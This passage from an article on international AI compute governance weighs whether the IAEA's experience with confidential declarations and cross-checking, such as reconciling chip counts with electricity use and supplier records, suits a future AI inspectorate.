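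*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes an international body that would set standards, certify compliance through mechanisms on the chips and conduct audits when someone disputes the result. Without such a body, it argues, poorer countries might have to use chips whose controls others had designed and governed. The paper notes that governments would still have to apply any controls on chip exports themselves, as they do with nuclear exports.

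Krawec recommends a smaller step, an international research initiative on verification. It could be part of an existing organisation, such as the OECD's Global Partnership for AI, and would develop ways to measure computing and audit models. It would also work on formal standards, which inspectors need before they can call a result a violation. The initiative would not require a new treaty, and companies and governments from the United States and China could take part.

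### What the agency's experience is worth

If states wanted an inspectorate, the IAEA could offer its experience in handling confidential declarations and checking them against other information. A new body would lack that experience at first.

Krawec suggests that developers would be more willing to submit hardware inventories if the details stayed private. The IAEA already has secure systems and procedures for the confidential lists it receives from states, and handling a list of chips would be much like handling a list of uranium containers. Model weights would be harder to handle, because anyone who obtained them would have the product itself, and the agency has no experience of protecting a frontier model for a company.

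Cross-checking is more distinctive. Krawec attributes the agency's effectiveness to it, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly recommends the agency's overlapping checks as a model for controlling computing power. Suppose a data centre declares 11,400 chips, its electricity use suggests 13,000, and its suppliers report delivering 12,000. An evaluator would have to decide which figure is least reliable, what could innocently explain the differences and which question to ask, and IAEA staff make judgements of this kind every year.

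IAEA inspectors rely on a thorough knowledge of what is normal at a nuclear plant. They would not know how often chips fail, how much cooling a server needs or why a training run might stop halfway. The agency would have to learn this from data-centre engineers, as would a new body set up to oversee AI. The agency's records would not help, since they concern nuclear material.

A new organisation could also acquire much of the IAEA's method. The agency publishes its terms and statistical formulas, and former staff such as Krawec can explain how the tools fit together. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also uses confidential declarations and inspections, so the IAEA is not the only model. Hiring former IAEA evaluators or borrowing serving ones would probably save a new body some years of trial and error. The agency's experience is a good reason to involve it in designing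 an AI inspectorate, though only a weak one for putting the inspectorate inside the agency.
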